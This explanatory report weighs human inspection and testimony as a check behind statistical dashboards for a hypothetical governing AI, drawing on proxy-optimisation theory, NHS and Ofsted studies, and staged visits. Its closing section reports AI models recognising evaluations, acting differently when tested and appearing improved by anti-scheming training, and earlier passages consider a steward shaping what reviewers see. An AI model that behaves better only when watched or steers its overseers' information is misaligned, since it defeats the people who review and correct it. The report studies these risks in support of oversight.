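# Qualitative human review as a safeguard behind metrics, and how it can be manipulated

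## Judging an AI steward by indicators, and the case for human review

A society that let an AI system make most of its important decisions would need some way to tell whether the system was governing well. The obvious way is to track statistics such as life expectancy, income and crime. But even if the system reported these figures honestly and they improved every year, they could miss a decline in other things people care about. Statistical offices measure badly, or not at all, whether people run their own lives, whether neighbours trust each other, and whether work means anything to those who do it.

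This report calls such a system a *steward*, whether it is one AI or a group of them. An *indicator* is a number people use to judge how well things are going, and a set of indicators is a *dashboard*. Indicators are nearly always *proxies*, measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as life expectancy for health or recorded crime for safety. An *unmeasured value* is something people care about that no indicator in use tracks. *Qualitative review* is human judgement based on observation, testimony, discussion or expertise rather than a fixed score. Examples include inspectors walking through a hospital, specialists reading a policy closely, panels of citizens questioning officials, and employees reporting what their employer hides. People who distrust dashboards often look to qualitative review as a *backstop*, a second check that catches problems that don't show up in the numbers.

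### The case for handing over decisions

No society has an AI steward, but the idea has serious advocates. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should come to make most high-stakes decisions. (Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought.) He argues that developers can build AIs with moral aims from the start, whereas evolution shaped human character with no regard for morality, and he sees no obvious ceiling on how scrupulous or compassionate AIs could become. He also expects a world with superintelligent machines to pose problems that people may be too slow or too limited to solve, including threats that may call for a response faster than any person can give. Like many others, he fears gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence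 to systems that merely chase profit, so he wants stewards that reflect on moral questions and change their values when the arguments warrant it.

He also sets conditions for handing over most critical decisions. People should first have strong evidence that the AIs harbour no hidden schemes. This could come from consistent good conduct in important situations where the AIs could have misbehaved, or from research that reads an AI's motives directly from its internal workings. The AIs should be good at philosophy, and one test is to survey professional philosophers on whether they rate the AIs above the best humans. The AIs should also be open to revising their values, have preferences that stay stable unless there is good reason to change them, and be intelligent enough for the decisions in question. Finally, they should have a record of good low-stakes decisions, such as those involved in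 running a company, followed by a period in which people make the high-stakes decisions in consultation with them.

Nearly everything on that list requires someone's judgement. A count of incidents cannot show whether an AI behaved well out of good character or because it knew people were watching. A company's profits are themselves an indicator, and a system that did well by shareholders might have done so at the expense of things the accounts leave out. The survey of philosophers depends on people being able to recognise ability greater than their own. Bentham's Bulldog defends that assumption in a follow-up essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, by pointing out that it is easier to see that Derek Parfit, a celebrated moral philosopher, does excellent work than to match it. He proposes that philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether they agree with the conclusions,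 and that the best of those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. He concedes that graders might at some point be unable to recognise greater ability, and he puts only about 60% on its being possible, even in principle, to build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Forethought, in its summary of a podcast with him, lists as an open question whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy at all.

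So human review is useful before any handover, but its role afterwards is less clear. If handover comes early, Bentham's Bulldog would like a legal process through which humans could take back control. But he opposes a human veto over the AIs' decisions, arguing that an amateur with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would not improve Carlsen's play. The two positions are compatible, since a right to take back control is not a veto over each decision. Still, to use that right well, people have to be able to tell when things have gone wrong. The chess comparison is less helpful here than it seems, because in chess everyone agrees on what counts as winning and can see the result on the board, while in government it is in doubt how well things are going. Bentham's Bulldog also expects the most valuable advice from AIs to be advice that people dislike, so on his view a public complaint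 about the steward could be evidence that either the steward or the public is wrong.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Doubts about governing by numbers are much older than AI. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 paper *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The social scientist Donald Campbell argued that the more a social indicator matters for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". According to *Building less-flawed metrics*, Campbell, who seems to have made his point first, was describing how participants exploit a metric, while Goodhart was describing how an inference about a system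 breaks down when the rules change. The popular version, that a measure becomes a bad measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase.

The historian Jerry Muller (2018) gives examples of both dishonest and honest failure. When police officers' promotion depends on the rate of major crime in their district, some leave crimes unrecorded or downgrade them to minor ones. When surgeons' success rates become public, some refuse patients with complicated conditions. An audit could in principle expose the false police figures. It would not help with the surgeons' figures, which may all be true, because the harm falls on patients who were refused surgery and so never enter the statistics. The second kind of failure is more troubling for a society with a steward because it requires no lying.

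Indicators may mislead even when a steward has no bad intentions. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimisation breaks the link between a proxy and a goal. Picking the highest scores also selects for errors that inflate them. Extreme scores may come from conditions unlike those in which people first saw the score and the goal go together. An intervention can cut the causal connection between them, as when a teacher alters the grades. And an agent with goals of its own can exploit the metric. Only the last of these involves a conflict of aims, so a steward that sincerely wanted what people want, but relied on indicators because it had nothing better, would still face the other three.

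### A model of what a dashboard leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses mathematically how bad things can get. In its model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, each of which people value. A human gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world step by step to raise the proxy. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The paper's example is a site that recommends content. Its designers value the plain sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. If the system optimises only two of these, whichever two they are, the sum rises for a while, levels off and then drops.

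A smaller example shows the mechanism. Suppose people care equally about health, safety and self-direction (how far they run their own lives), and that the value of a state is the sum of the three levels. A level of *x* costs 2ˣ units of resources, so each further point doubles the cost: level 2 costs 4 units, level 3 costs 8, level 4 costs 16. The society has 24 units to spend, and self-direction cannot fall below 0. The dashboard shows only health and safety, and the steward raises their total. (The cost rule is the one that Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper discussed below, uses for a case with two attributes.)

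| Health | Safety | Self-direction | Dashboard total | Full value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 2 | 6.64 | 8.64 |
| 3.46 | 3.46 | 1 | 6.92 | 7.92 |
| 3.52 | 3.52 | 0 | 7.05 | 7.05 |

At the start, self-direction takes up 16 of the 24 units. Moving half of those to health and safety brings the society to the best state its 24 units allow, with a full value of 9. The steward has no reason to stop there, because the next shift also raises the dashboard total. Giving up another point of self-direction frees 4 units, which raise health and safety by about a third of a point each. The dashboard total rises from 6 to 6.64, while the full value falls from 9 to 8.64. By the fourth row, people are worse off than at the start, even though the dashboard total has risen at every step and all its numbers are accurate.

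Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the result in the last row does not depend on the particular numbers chosen. They assume that the proxy rises whenever any attribute it lists rises, that more of any attribute always uses up more resources, that both relations are continuous, and that each attribute has a lowest possible level. Under these assumptions, if the optimisation settles at a final state, every unlisted attribute is at its lowest level in that state. If an unlisted attribute were above its lowest level, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a listed attribute. This would raise the proxy, so the state could not be final.

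The model's most important further assumption is that the robot pushes the proxy as far as it will go. Neth notes that philosophers dispute whether AI systems maximise in this way, and the stewards that Bentham's Bulldog has in mind would pursue the good rather than high scores on a dashboard. The model is still relevant to them to the extent that people use the dashboard to select, train or retain them. Each of these uses creates pressure towards the listed attributes, whatever the steward's own aims.

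Reaching the floor need not be a disaster, because the floor may be high. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore prove a second theorem about when optimising a proxy leads to an arbitrarily large loss of value. It assumes compactness, which means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. Under that condition, full value eventually falls below any given level, provided that the floor of some unlisted attribute is low enough.

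Neth objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it establishes harm only if the floor is low, which it may not be. If the floor of self-direction in the example above is 2, perhaps because an entrenched right protects that much of it, the steward stops at the third row, with people better off (8.64) than at the start (8). The condition is too strong because it rules out any scale of value with a limit on how bad things can get, though Neth shows that the same harmful pattern can appear on such scales.

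He proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that at least one unlisted attribute is above its floor in the best feasible state, which implies that maximising the proxy misses that state. *Actual Balance* requires that some unlisted attribute is above its floor today, and that every feasible state in which that attribute sits at its floor is worse than today. This implies that maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if the optimiser had done nothing. The example meets both conditions with a floor of 0, but only the first with a floor of 2.

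The objection changes what someone worried about a steward has to show, though it does not make the dashboard adequate. They have to make it plausible that the omitted attribute matters a good deal now and could fall far. They need not claim that the possible losses are unlimited, or even that value comes in exact amounts, since Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse. Whether the attribute matters that much and could fall that far are factual questions about a particular society, and a dashboard that omits it cannot help answer them. Neth also acknowledges that his results concern the long run and do not indicate how soon the damage comes. In the example, the first move is pure gain, so a steward's early successes could be real and still be weak evidence of what happens later.

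### Adding indicators

Tracking more attributes on the dashboard helps. If the steward in the example tracked only health, it would push the other two attributes to zero and leave people with a full value of about 4.5. Tracking safety as well would raise that value to 7.05, and tracking all three would raise it to 9, the highest the society can achieve.

But the last step may not be possible. Neth points out that even a set of proxies misses whatever people cannot measure. Attributes are usually left off a dashboard because they are hard to measure. A survey question about how free people feel would add some measure of self-direction, but the response would be another proxy, and the steward could raise it without improving self-direction.

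A dashboard that covers most things also doesn't guarantee that most of the value is safe. Suppose the floor of self-direction in the example were −5 instead of 0 (zero is just a point on the scale, and a negative level means something worse). The dashboard still covers two of the three attributes. Its final total is now 7.17 instead of 7.05, a change that a reader would barely notice, but the full value is 2.17 instead of 7.05. How much a society loses depends on how far the missing attribute can fall, and we can't learn that by counting the attributes on the dashboard.

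### Revising the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies that would let people keep using proxies. In the first, the robot holds every unlisted attribute constant. This works in their model, but they admit that it is hard to make a machine leave alone a large set of things that nobody has listed. In the second, the human keeps revising the objective. At regular intervals the human looks at the state of the world and confirms the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off.

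To choose a new proxy, the human compares the attributes by what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity. This is the extra value from a little more of an attribute, divided by the extra resources required, or roughly how much good the next unit of resources would do there. At the start of the example, a unit does four times as much good in health or safety as in self-direction, so a dashboard of health and safety is the right one for the time being. At the second row, all three sensitivities are equal. After that, self-direction has the greatest sensitivity, and anyone who knew that would put it on the dashboard or stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, a human who keeps choosing the most sensitive attributes will improve the outcome at every step until the leading sensitivities are equal.

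The conditions are demanding. The human must see the whole state of the world, including unlisted attributes. The robot must be efficient, meaning that it sacrifices an unlisted attribute only when doing so improves a listed one. (Without that condition, the safest policy in the model is to switch the robot off immediately.) The world must change slowly relative to the time between reviews, and the robot must not hinder the human's ability to revise the objective.

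Neth objects that the remedy requires people to observe every attribute and know its sensitivity, and people who could do that would hardly need proxies. He prefers a more modest policy, "chill optimization", in which people let the system improve the proxy, stop it as soon as things seem to be getting worse overall, then try to build a better proxy and start again. This policy is not guaranteed to reach the best state, or even to improve on the starting point, since the first step may do harm. But people need much less knowledge to use it, only an overall sense of whether life is getting better or worse. He doubts that they can always have even that, because harm from the system may appear late, and a decline may have some other cause, such as a natural disaster. The policy also requires a system that lets people switch it off.

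### The backstop reply

Both remedies rely on someone who can tell when the numbers are misleading. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) urged evaluators of social programmes to systematically gather the judgments of a programme's staff, its clients and their families, and observers in the community. If those judgments contradict the figures, he argued, evaluators should treat the figures as suspect until they understand why. He compared this with a physics laboratory, where meters often go wrong and people usually discover the fault because they have a rough idea of what the meter should show. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, gave similar advice for AI, recommending that people use several metrics, combine them with qualitative accounts, and involve those whom a system affects most.

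Campbell thought that qualitative observers could be wrong too. One American school programme planned to have five anthropologists study a single city's school system for five years. They had no experience of other American school systems, they arrived after the programme had begun, and the plan included no comparable system for them to study. Campbell doubted that they could tell which of their observations were effects of the programme, though he reserved final judgement until he could read their results. Reviewers who first looked closely at a society several years after a steward took over would face a similar difficulty.

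Applied to a steward, the backstop reply grants that indicators miss things and that a steward under pressure to raise them might sacrifice what they miss. It then says that human reviewers would notice and put a stop to it. As an argument it has four premises:

1. Reviewers receive information that the indicators lack.
2. They judge that information correctly.
3. The steward does not control it.
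4. Their verdict has consequences.

If all four premises hold, people will discover a serious loss that the dashboard misses and act on it. The premises closely match what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had to assume. In their model, the human sees the unlisted attributes, knows which of them now matter most, faces a robot that does not interfere, and can give it a new objective or switch it off. Each of these assumptions would need evidence for a real steward.

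Human review can fail in several ordinary ways. Inspectors may see the same records that officials used to compile the indicators. Experts may misread what they see, or mistake an unfamiliar improvement for a decline. A steward that runs the transport, the archives and the press office has many chances to shape what a visitor sees, and can do so without lying by choosing which true facts to present. A damning report may lead to nothing, or come too late to matter.

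Even partial success helps. In the table above, people are better off than at the start if reviewers call a halt at the third row, but not if they wait until the fourth. The reply can therefore still hold if reviewers make a fair number of mistakes, as long as they raise the alarm early. It is more dangerous for several forms of review to fail together. Unlike the physicist's broken meter, a steward could influence what reviewers see, how they interpret it and what happens to their report, all at once. Several forms of review might then agree only because the steward had influenced them all. The sections below test the premises against evidence, beginning with what people learn by going to look.

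## Field observation and inspection: what visitors see and what can be staged for them

Inspectors usually visit for a day or a week and judge what they find against a list of standards. Ethnographers, who study a group by spending time among its members, may stay for months or years. The backstop reply holds only if these visitors learn things that the indicators leave out. Evidence from English hospitals and schools suggests that they often do, but some visitors have seen only what their hosts prepared for them.

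### How observers notice what nobody counted

An ethnographer starts with few fixed questions and stays long enough for people to get used to being observed and return to their ordinary habits. The ethnographer asks open questions, such as "What happened on the last shift?", and talks to porters, cleaners and patients as well as directors. They write down whatever seems odd, often before knowing whether it matters, and sort the notes into categories later. This method is slow and hard to repeat, but it can reveal problems that a questionnaire doesn't cover.

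Observation can also show how people produce a number. English intensive care units in a national safety programme had to report their rates of bloodstream infection, and a team led by Mary Dixon-Woods, who studies the quality of healthcare, watched them do it. *What Counts?* (2012) reported that units differed in when they sent blood for testing, how they interpreted the definition of an infection and how they compiled the figures. Two units with the same reported rate could therefore have quite different amounts of infection. The team found that these differences came from the practical difficulty of counting and not from cheating, so an audit that looked only for fraud would have missed them.

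*Culture and behaviour in the English National Health Service* (Dixon-Woods, Baker and colleagues, 2013) reports a larger programme covering the whole of England's National Health Service (NHS). It combined more than 650 hours of observation with about 300 interviews, surveys of patients and staff, and the minutes of 71 hospital and health-service boards. The researchers found excellent and poor care side by side, sometimes in the same organisation, a difference that an overall average would blur. Frontline staff blamed problems on thin staffing, weak systems and poor leadership, while some senior managers blamed the culture and behaviour of frontline staff. A visitor who spoke only to managers would have missed this disagreement.

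The programme's survey data give some reason to take the staff seriously. Hospitals whose staff felt engaged and well supported had lower death rates than would be expected for their patients, and where staff reported heavy pressure, patients reported too few nurses. Good management might produce both contented staff and healthy patients, but these correlations would be surprising if staff complaints were mostly noise.

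Some failures are too small to appear on any dashboard. *The friends and family test*, a study of why NHS staff would or would not recommend their own organisation, quotes an operating department practitioner whose father was blind and could not feed himself. Ward staff put his meals on the table and left, and his family came in to find the food still there. A record of meals delivered would not have shown that he had not been fed.

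### Soft intelligence and the wish for good news

*Beyond metrics?* (Martin, McKee and Dixon-Woods, 2015) uses the term *soft intelligence* for seeking out and interpreting information that is hard to count. It draws on the same NHS programme's interviews with 107 senior people, most of them managers or clinicians. Almost none of them doubted the value of such information. One chief executive said that people at the top tend not to see what happens on the wards from day to day. A deputy director of infection control reported loving dashboards, but worried that they were growing so large that something would get lost in them.

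Managers had more trouble deciding what to do with soft information than collecting it. A complaint heard on a ward might be the first sign of a disaster or the result of one person's bad day. Some managers waited until many people had made the same complaint. This filters out personal grudges, but it also ignores the lone dissenter, who may be the only person still shocked where bad care has become normal. Other managers checked complaints against statistics, for example by comparing a report of dirty wards with infection rates. Managers also used patients' stories to add emotional force to arguments they had already built on figures, but these stories added no new information.

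Another approach was to collect opinions systematically, with comment cards or random invitations to former patients. This reaches people who would otherwise stay silent. But Martin and colleagues think it can miss unexpected remarks, and they also want unstructured conversations in which managers treat dissent as a reason to look further. One interviewee, who worked in clinical governance, visited a relative in hospital and found the basic care adequate but the nurses' attitude appalling. The interviewee raised this with the hospital's advice service but could not name a specific fault, and its staff became defensive.

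In a society with a steward, checking complaints against statistics would be the most damaging habit, because reviewers who believe a complaint only when the dashboard supports it will dismiss every complaint about an unmeasured value. Campbell instead advised treating the figures as suspect when informed people contradict them. Complaints can be mistaken too, so a sensible reviewer would use each to check the other. Martin and colleagues' interviews record what senior people found useful, but not how often those people were right, so they do not show how many failures soft intelligence catches.

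Whether leaders hear bad news also depends on whether they want to hear it. Dixon-Woods and colleagues distinguish *problem-sensing* organisations, which look for their own weaknesses, from *comfort-seeking* ones, which look for reassurance. Problem-sensing leaders listen to patients and staff, visit wards unannounced, shadow employees, briefly swap jobs with them or send in people posing as patients. Comfort-seeking leaders gather a narrow range of data, focus on showing outsiders that they comply with requirements, and may dismiss critical staff as whiners. Dixon-Woods and Martin (2023) add that comfort-seekers draw too much confidence from the data they already have.

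Visitors can be misled even when no one lies. A governance guide from NHS Providers uses the term "structural secrecy" for how an organisation's structure and information channels can keep people from understanding what is happening. Frontline staff do sometimes suspect dishonesty. In *NHS healthcare worker experiences of moral injury*, a small interview study, most participants felt that those higher up gave a false impression of the state of the service.

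### Tests of whether inspection adds information

Inspection is easier to test than ethnography, because inspectors give many institutions comparable grades. One of the best tests is Hussain's (2015) study of Ofsted, England's national school inspectorate, *Subjective performance evaluation in the public sector*, which he describes at more length in Education Next's *The School Inspector Calls*. Ofsted's inspectors gave a school at most two or three days' notice. They spent a day or two in a primary school, watched lessons, talked to pupils and parents, and combined what they saw with the school's test results into a grade. Between 2006 and 2009 they failed 6% of schools. They relied heavily, but not entirely, on test scores, since about a quarter of the schools in the bottom quarter for test results still got one of the top two grades.

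Hussain tested whether inspectors' grades added information beyond test scores. He used a national survey, unseen by the inspectors, in which 14-year-olds described their teachers' practices, such as keeping order and checking homework, and parents described their satisfaction with the school. He then compared schools with similar test results, intake and location. Students at schools graded two steps higher reported better teaching practices, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). A rise of 50 percentiles in the national ranking of test scores went with an improvement of only 0.15. Parents' satisfaction was 0.17 higher at schools graded two steps higher, and test scores had no statistically significant association with it once he accounted for the grade.

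So the inspectors had picked up something that the scores did not show, though the effects are modest. The result for parents is the weaker evidence of the two, since Ofsted publishes its reports and some parents may have been happier because they had read a good one. Fourteen-year-olds are less likely to have read a report before describing how their teachers mark homework.

Hussain also measured how a failing grade affects test scores. Because a school that fails after an unlucky year will probably improve anyway, he compared schools that failed between September and November with schools that failed after the May tests, too late to affect that year's scores. Failing early raised that year's scores for 11-year-olds by 0.12 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.07 to 0.09 in English. The weakest pupils gained most, and a gain of 0.05 remained three years later, after the children had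 moved to other schools. This lasting gain is evidence against the idea that teachers had only coached pupils for the test. The inspectors' verdict thus had the consequences that the backstop reply requires, at least for test scores.

*Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared metrics with inspections more directly, by checking hospital risk scores against the ratings from 103 later inspections by large specialist teams. The scores came from Intelligent Monitoring, a tool used by England's hospital regulator, the Care Quality Commission. It assessed each NHS trust (an organisation running one or more hospitals) on about 150 indicators, giving 1 point for risk, 2 for elevated risk and 0 otherwise. A trust's risk score was its total as a percentage of the maximum possible. For example, a trust with 100 applicable indicators, ten showing risk and two showing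 elevated risk, would score 14 out of 200, or 7%, which was enough to put it in the highest-risk band.

| Risk score before the inspection | Inspectors rated the trust good or outstanding | Inspectors rated it as requiring improvement or inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| High (bands 1 to 3) | 11 | 39 |
| Low (bands 4 to 6) | 10 | 43 |

The score did not help identify poor trusts. Inspectors gave one of the two lower ratings to 78% of the high-risk trusts and 81% of the low-risk trusts. The score classified 49 of the 103 trusts correctly, while assuming that every trust was poor would have been correct for 82. The score was somewhat better at identifying the very worst trusts. Inspectors rated six of the 27 trusts in the top risk band inadequate, compared with seven of the other 76. A regulator that inspected only the top band would still have missed those seven.

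The study can't establish that human judgement worked better than the tool. Griffiths and colleagues point out that the tool may have been too crude, that trust-wide data may hide pockets of bad care, or that inspectors and indicators may measure different things. They also allow that the inspectors' ratings may have been unreliable. The regulator may also have moved some inspections forward or back because of other information, which complicates the findings.

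Two studies published in 2017 tested how often inspectors agree. In *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, Boyd and colleagues asked hospital inspectors to rate ten short descriptions of services taken from real inspection reports. Agreement varied widely from one description to the next, and professional background explained little of the variation. Simulated groups of inspectors were more consistent than individuals. In the other study, Ofsted sent two inspectors to judge the same schools independently, and they reached the same conclusion in 22 of 24 cases. But their task was easier, because in these short inspections they only had to decide whether a school already rated good should stay good or needed a full inspection.

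Disagreement of this kind weakens the link between ratings and any other measure, so part of the mismatch in the table may come from the inspectors, though this is unlikely to explain all of it. LSE's *Predicting inspection outcomes* reports that patients, taken together, can identify poor hospital care, which suggests that they notice real differences the risk score had missed. King's College London recounts that the regulator later built a new tool after studying which indicators were most strongly related to inspectors' ratings, in effect using human judgement to choose its indicators. This helps only while the inspectors' judgement stays independent of the people whose performance the indicators measure.

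Inspectors also know which sites to visit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. The extra inspections were assigned at random, and compliance rose only slightly. These random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose. When choosing for itself, the regulator visited half the plants less than once a year, but visited those where it expected the worst pollution perhaps ten times a year.

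The researchers then used the experiment to estimate a model of the regulator's choices. In their simulations, inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, though that figure depends on the model. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, but officials still had useful hunches about where to look. A steward that could influence those hunches could keep inspectors away from problems without changing anything at the sites, so some random visits are worth having even if they find less on average.

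### Mid Staffordshire

The scandal at Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust, is the case people in England cite most often for listening to patients over statistics. Between 2005 and 2009 staff left some patients in soiled sheets or with food and water out of reach. Families complained, and in late 2007 Julie Bailey, whose mother had died at the hospital, began a campaign with other relatives. Robert Francis, the lawyer who led the public inquiry, found that the trust's leaders and the bodies overseeing it had missed or discounted the warnings for years. Martin and colleagues recount that hospital leaders preferred information that reflected well on the trust, and the inquiry found that "Statistics and reports were preferred to patient experience data". Dixon-Woods and colleagues note that Francis blamed an institutional culture that tolerated poor standards.

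But a statistic also helped to bring the investigators in. In 2007 the health information company Dr Foster published a mortality ratio for each hospital trust, which compares deaths with the number expected for patients of that age and condition. A ratio of 100 means that deaths were as expected, and Mid Staffordshire's was 127. The trust's managers put this down largely to errors in how clerks had coded patients' illnesses. Alerts about deaths from particular conditions followed, and the Healthcare Commission, then the regulator, found the trust's explanations unconvincing and opened an investigation in 2008. Its investigators talked to patients, relatives and staff and looked at how the wards worked, and their 2009 report described what had gone wrong.

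The mortality figures helped the regulator see where to look, and people on the wards could explain what was happening there. Neither would have been enough alone, because relatives had been complaining without result and a high death rate could have been an artefact, as the managers claimed. Francis warned against using the figures to estimate how many deaths were avoidable. This case doesn't fit neatly with the picture of review as a second check behind the indicators, since here an indicator was the backstop when officials failed to listen. It also mattered that an outside company had published the ratio and that the regulator could reject the trust's explanation. A society with a steward would want some of its statistics to come from people the steward does not control.

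### Staged visits

Staging means arranging a place, a record or people's behaviour for a reviewer to see. It happened on a huge scale during China's Great Leap Forward, a campaign begun in 1958 to transform farming and industry rapidly. Local officials competed to report impossible harvests, and Mao Zedong and other leaders toured fields that seemed to confirm them. Mao's doctor, Li Zhisui, recalled in his memoir *The Private Life of Chairman Mao* (1994) that officials in Hubei province had peasants dig up rice from distant fields and replant it along Mao's route, so densely that it needed electric fans to keep it from rotting. Historians dispute parts of the memoir, but many other sources describe crops transplanted for show. The state took grain from the villages on the basis of the inflated harvests, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

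Some visitors found out early. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, visited his home area in Hunan province in late 1958, talked to villagers and came to doubt the reported yields. When he criticised the campaign in a letter to Mao in 1959, Mao had him dismissed. Peng had good information and judged it well, but his criticism had no useful effect, and other officials learned from his dismissal to keep quiet.

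Liu Shaoqi, China's head of state, had also toured showcase communes in 1958, but he investigated differently when he returned to Hunan for about six weeks in April and May 1961. As Frank Dikötter describes in *Mao's Great Famine* (2010), he travelled with a small party, avoided the usual official receptions and stayed in the villages, at one point in a shed on a pig farm. At first people said little at meetings where local officials were present. He took off his cap, bowed and asked them to speak freely, and sought people out away from their leaders. In his childhood village, relatives and old acquaintances told him about hunger and deaths. He concluded that people had caused most of the disaster, with the weather playing a smaller part, and supported closing the communal canteens that villagers hated.

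In 1944 the SS staged what inspectors saw at Theresienstadt, a ghetto and transit camp in occupied Czechoslovakia from which it deported Jews to killing centres. After Danish Jews were deported to the camp, Denmark pressed for an inspection, and the SS agreed to a visit on 23 June 1944 by two Danish officials and Maurice Rossel, a delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross. The SS spent months preparing. It had prisoners paint houses, plant gardens and rehearse performances, and in May it deported about 7,500 people to Auschwitz to make the camp look less crowded. During the visit, the inspectors followed a planned route. They questioned the head of the Jewish council in the presence of SS officers, and he recited a prepared account.

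Rossel wrote a favourable report that compared the ghetto to an ordinary provincial town and accepted the claim that the SS did not send people on from there. His photographs showed real streets and real children. More than thirty years later, he told the film-maker Claude Lanzmann that he had expected a prisoner to slip him a message, but nobody had. Any prisoner who did so would have risked death. Prisoners would therefore have kept silent even if conditions were terrible, so he could infer almost nothing from their silence.

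Inspectors can also see an unusually good version of a place without any deceit. In the United States, the Joint Commission accredits hospitals and sends surveyors to them unannounced. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) asked whether patients fare differently during these visits. According to Fierce Healthcare's *The upside of surprise Joint Commission surveys*, they studied Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65, at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, and compared admissions during the visits with those in the three weeks before and after. Healthcare Dive reports that, overall, 7.03% of patients admitted during the visits died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the other weeks.

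At major teaching hospitals, the death rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93% during surveyors' visits. After adjusting for differences between patients, Barnett and colleagues put the fall at 0.38 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.03 to 0.74. Hospitals did not admit noticeably fewer patients during the visits or keep them for less time. The improvement also did not seem to come from the things surveyors check, such as infections. Miller's *Under Scrutiny* reports that the researchers suggested doctors and nurses were simply more vigilant because people were watching.

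These patients really did get better care, so this was hardly fraud, but the surveyors saw hospitals at their best. The staff could not prepare in advance for a surprise visit, but they could notice when the surveyors arrived. The effect is small, and the surveyors at any one hospital could not have detected it. Researchers found it by comparing deaths during visits with deaths in other weeks, which the hospitals also recorded. A reviewer of a steward could make the same comparison if the records were trustworthy, although it would not reveal anything the records left out.

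### What separated the visits that found the truth

The length of a visit and the visitor's freedom of movement both mattered. Mao and Rossel saw places that their hosts had chosen, on visits too short for much to go wrong with the staging. Liu stayed for weeks and could follow up what he heard. Keeping a whole village performing for a month is much harder than preparing a street for a day, and harder still when the visitor chooses the village.

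Liu and Peng also had something to compare their impressions with. They knew how people had lived in their home villages, and residents who knew them told them things that officials would not. Liu's relatives were an *independent channel*, a way for information to reach reviewers without passing through the people under review or anyone they control. Rossel had no such contacts in Theresienstadt. Reports about deportations and killings existed outside it, but his own report relied on what he saw and what the SS told him.

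Mao and Liu also differed greatly in attitude, and the distinction between problem-sensing and comfort-seeking fits well here. Mao wanted to hear of record harvests. By 1961 China's leaders knew that the villages were in serious trouble, and Liu went looking for the causes. His visit is a weaker test than it first appears, because he was one of the most powerful men in the country, already suspected the answer, and came after most of the deaths. Historical examples are also limited because people know about a staged visit only if someone later exposed it, so the most successful ones are missing from the record.

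Some of what helped Liu can be made routine. A review body could choose sites by lot, stay longer than hosts can easily keep up appearances, and interview people who have left. It could also hide who the evaluators will be. VoxDev's *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (2022) describes an experiment with state employees in China, in which uncertainty about who would evaluate them discouraged employees from trying to win over a particular evaluator and improved their work. Giving witnesses good reason to feel safe would be harder, especially if the steward they criticise also decides about their jobs or housing.

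People have little reason to stage a visit when the grade has no consequences, but human review can serve as a backstop to metrics only if its verdict counts. Hussain, Scrutinio and Telhaj (2026), in *The impact of subjective school ratings on principal compensation and turnover*, found that inspection ratings affect head teachers' salaries and how many of them leave state schools, and that a worse rating has a much larger effect than a better one. Campbell's warning about indicators also applies to visits, because the more weight a society gives to field reviews of its steward, the more the steward would have to gain from preparing for them.

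### Evaluation awareness in AI systems

People who test AI systems face the same difficulty. They put a system into an invented situation, such as one where it could gain by deceiving its users, and watch what it does. The test is informative only if the system would act the same way in real use. *Evaluation awareness* is an AI system's ability to tell that someone is testing or observing it.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave AI models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked them to judge which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, below a human comparison group's 0.92. Models did better on transcripts of an AI carrying out a task with tools than on transcripts of ordinary conversation.

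Anthropic's report on the safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) found that, in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated tests, the model wrote without being asked that it might be in a test. The rate of recognition could be higher, since a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns in the model's internal activity that they had linked to recognising tests, the model misbehaved more in some cases.

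In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions. The rate of such behaviour in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they also found that models misbehaved less when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better recognition of tests and might not carry over to real use.

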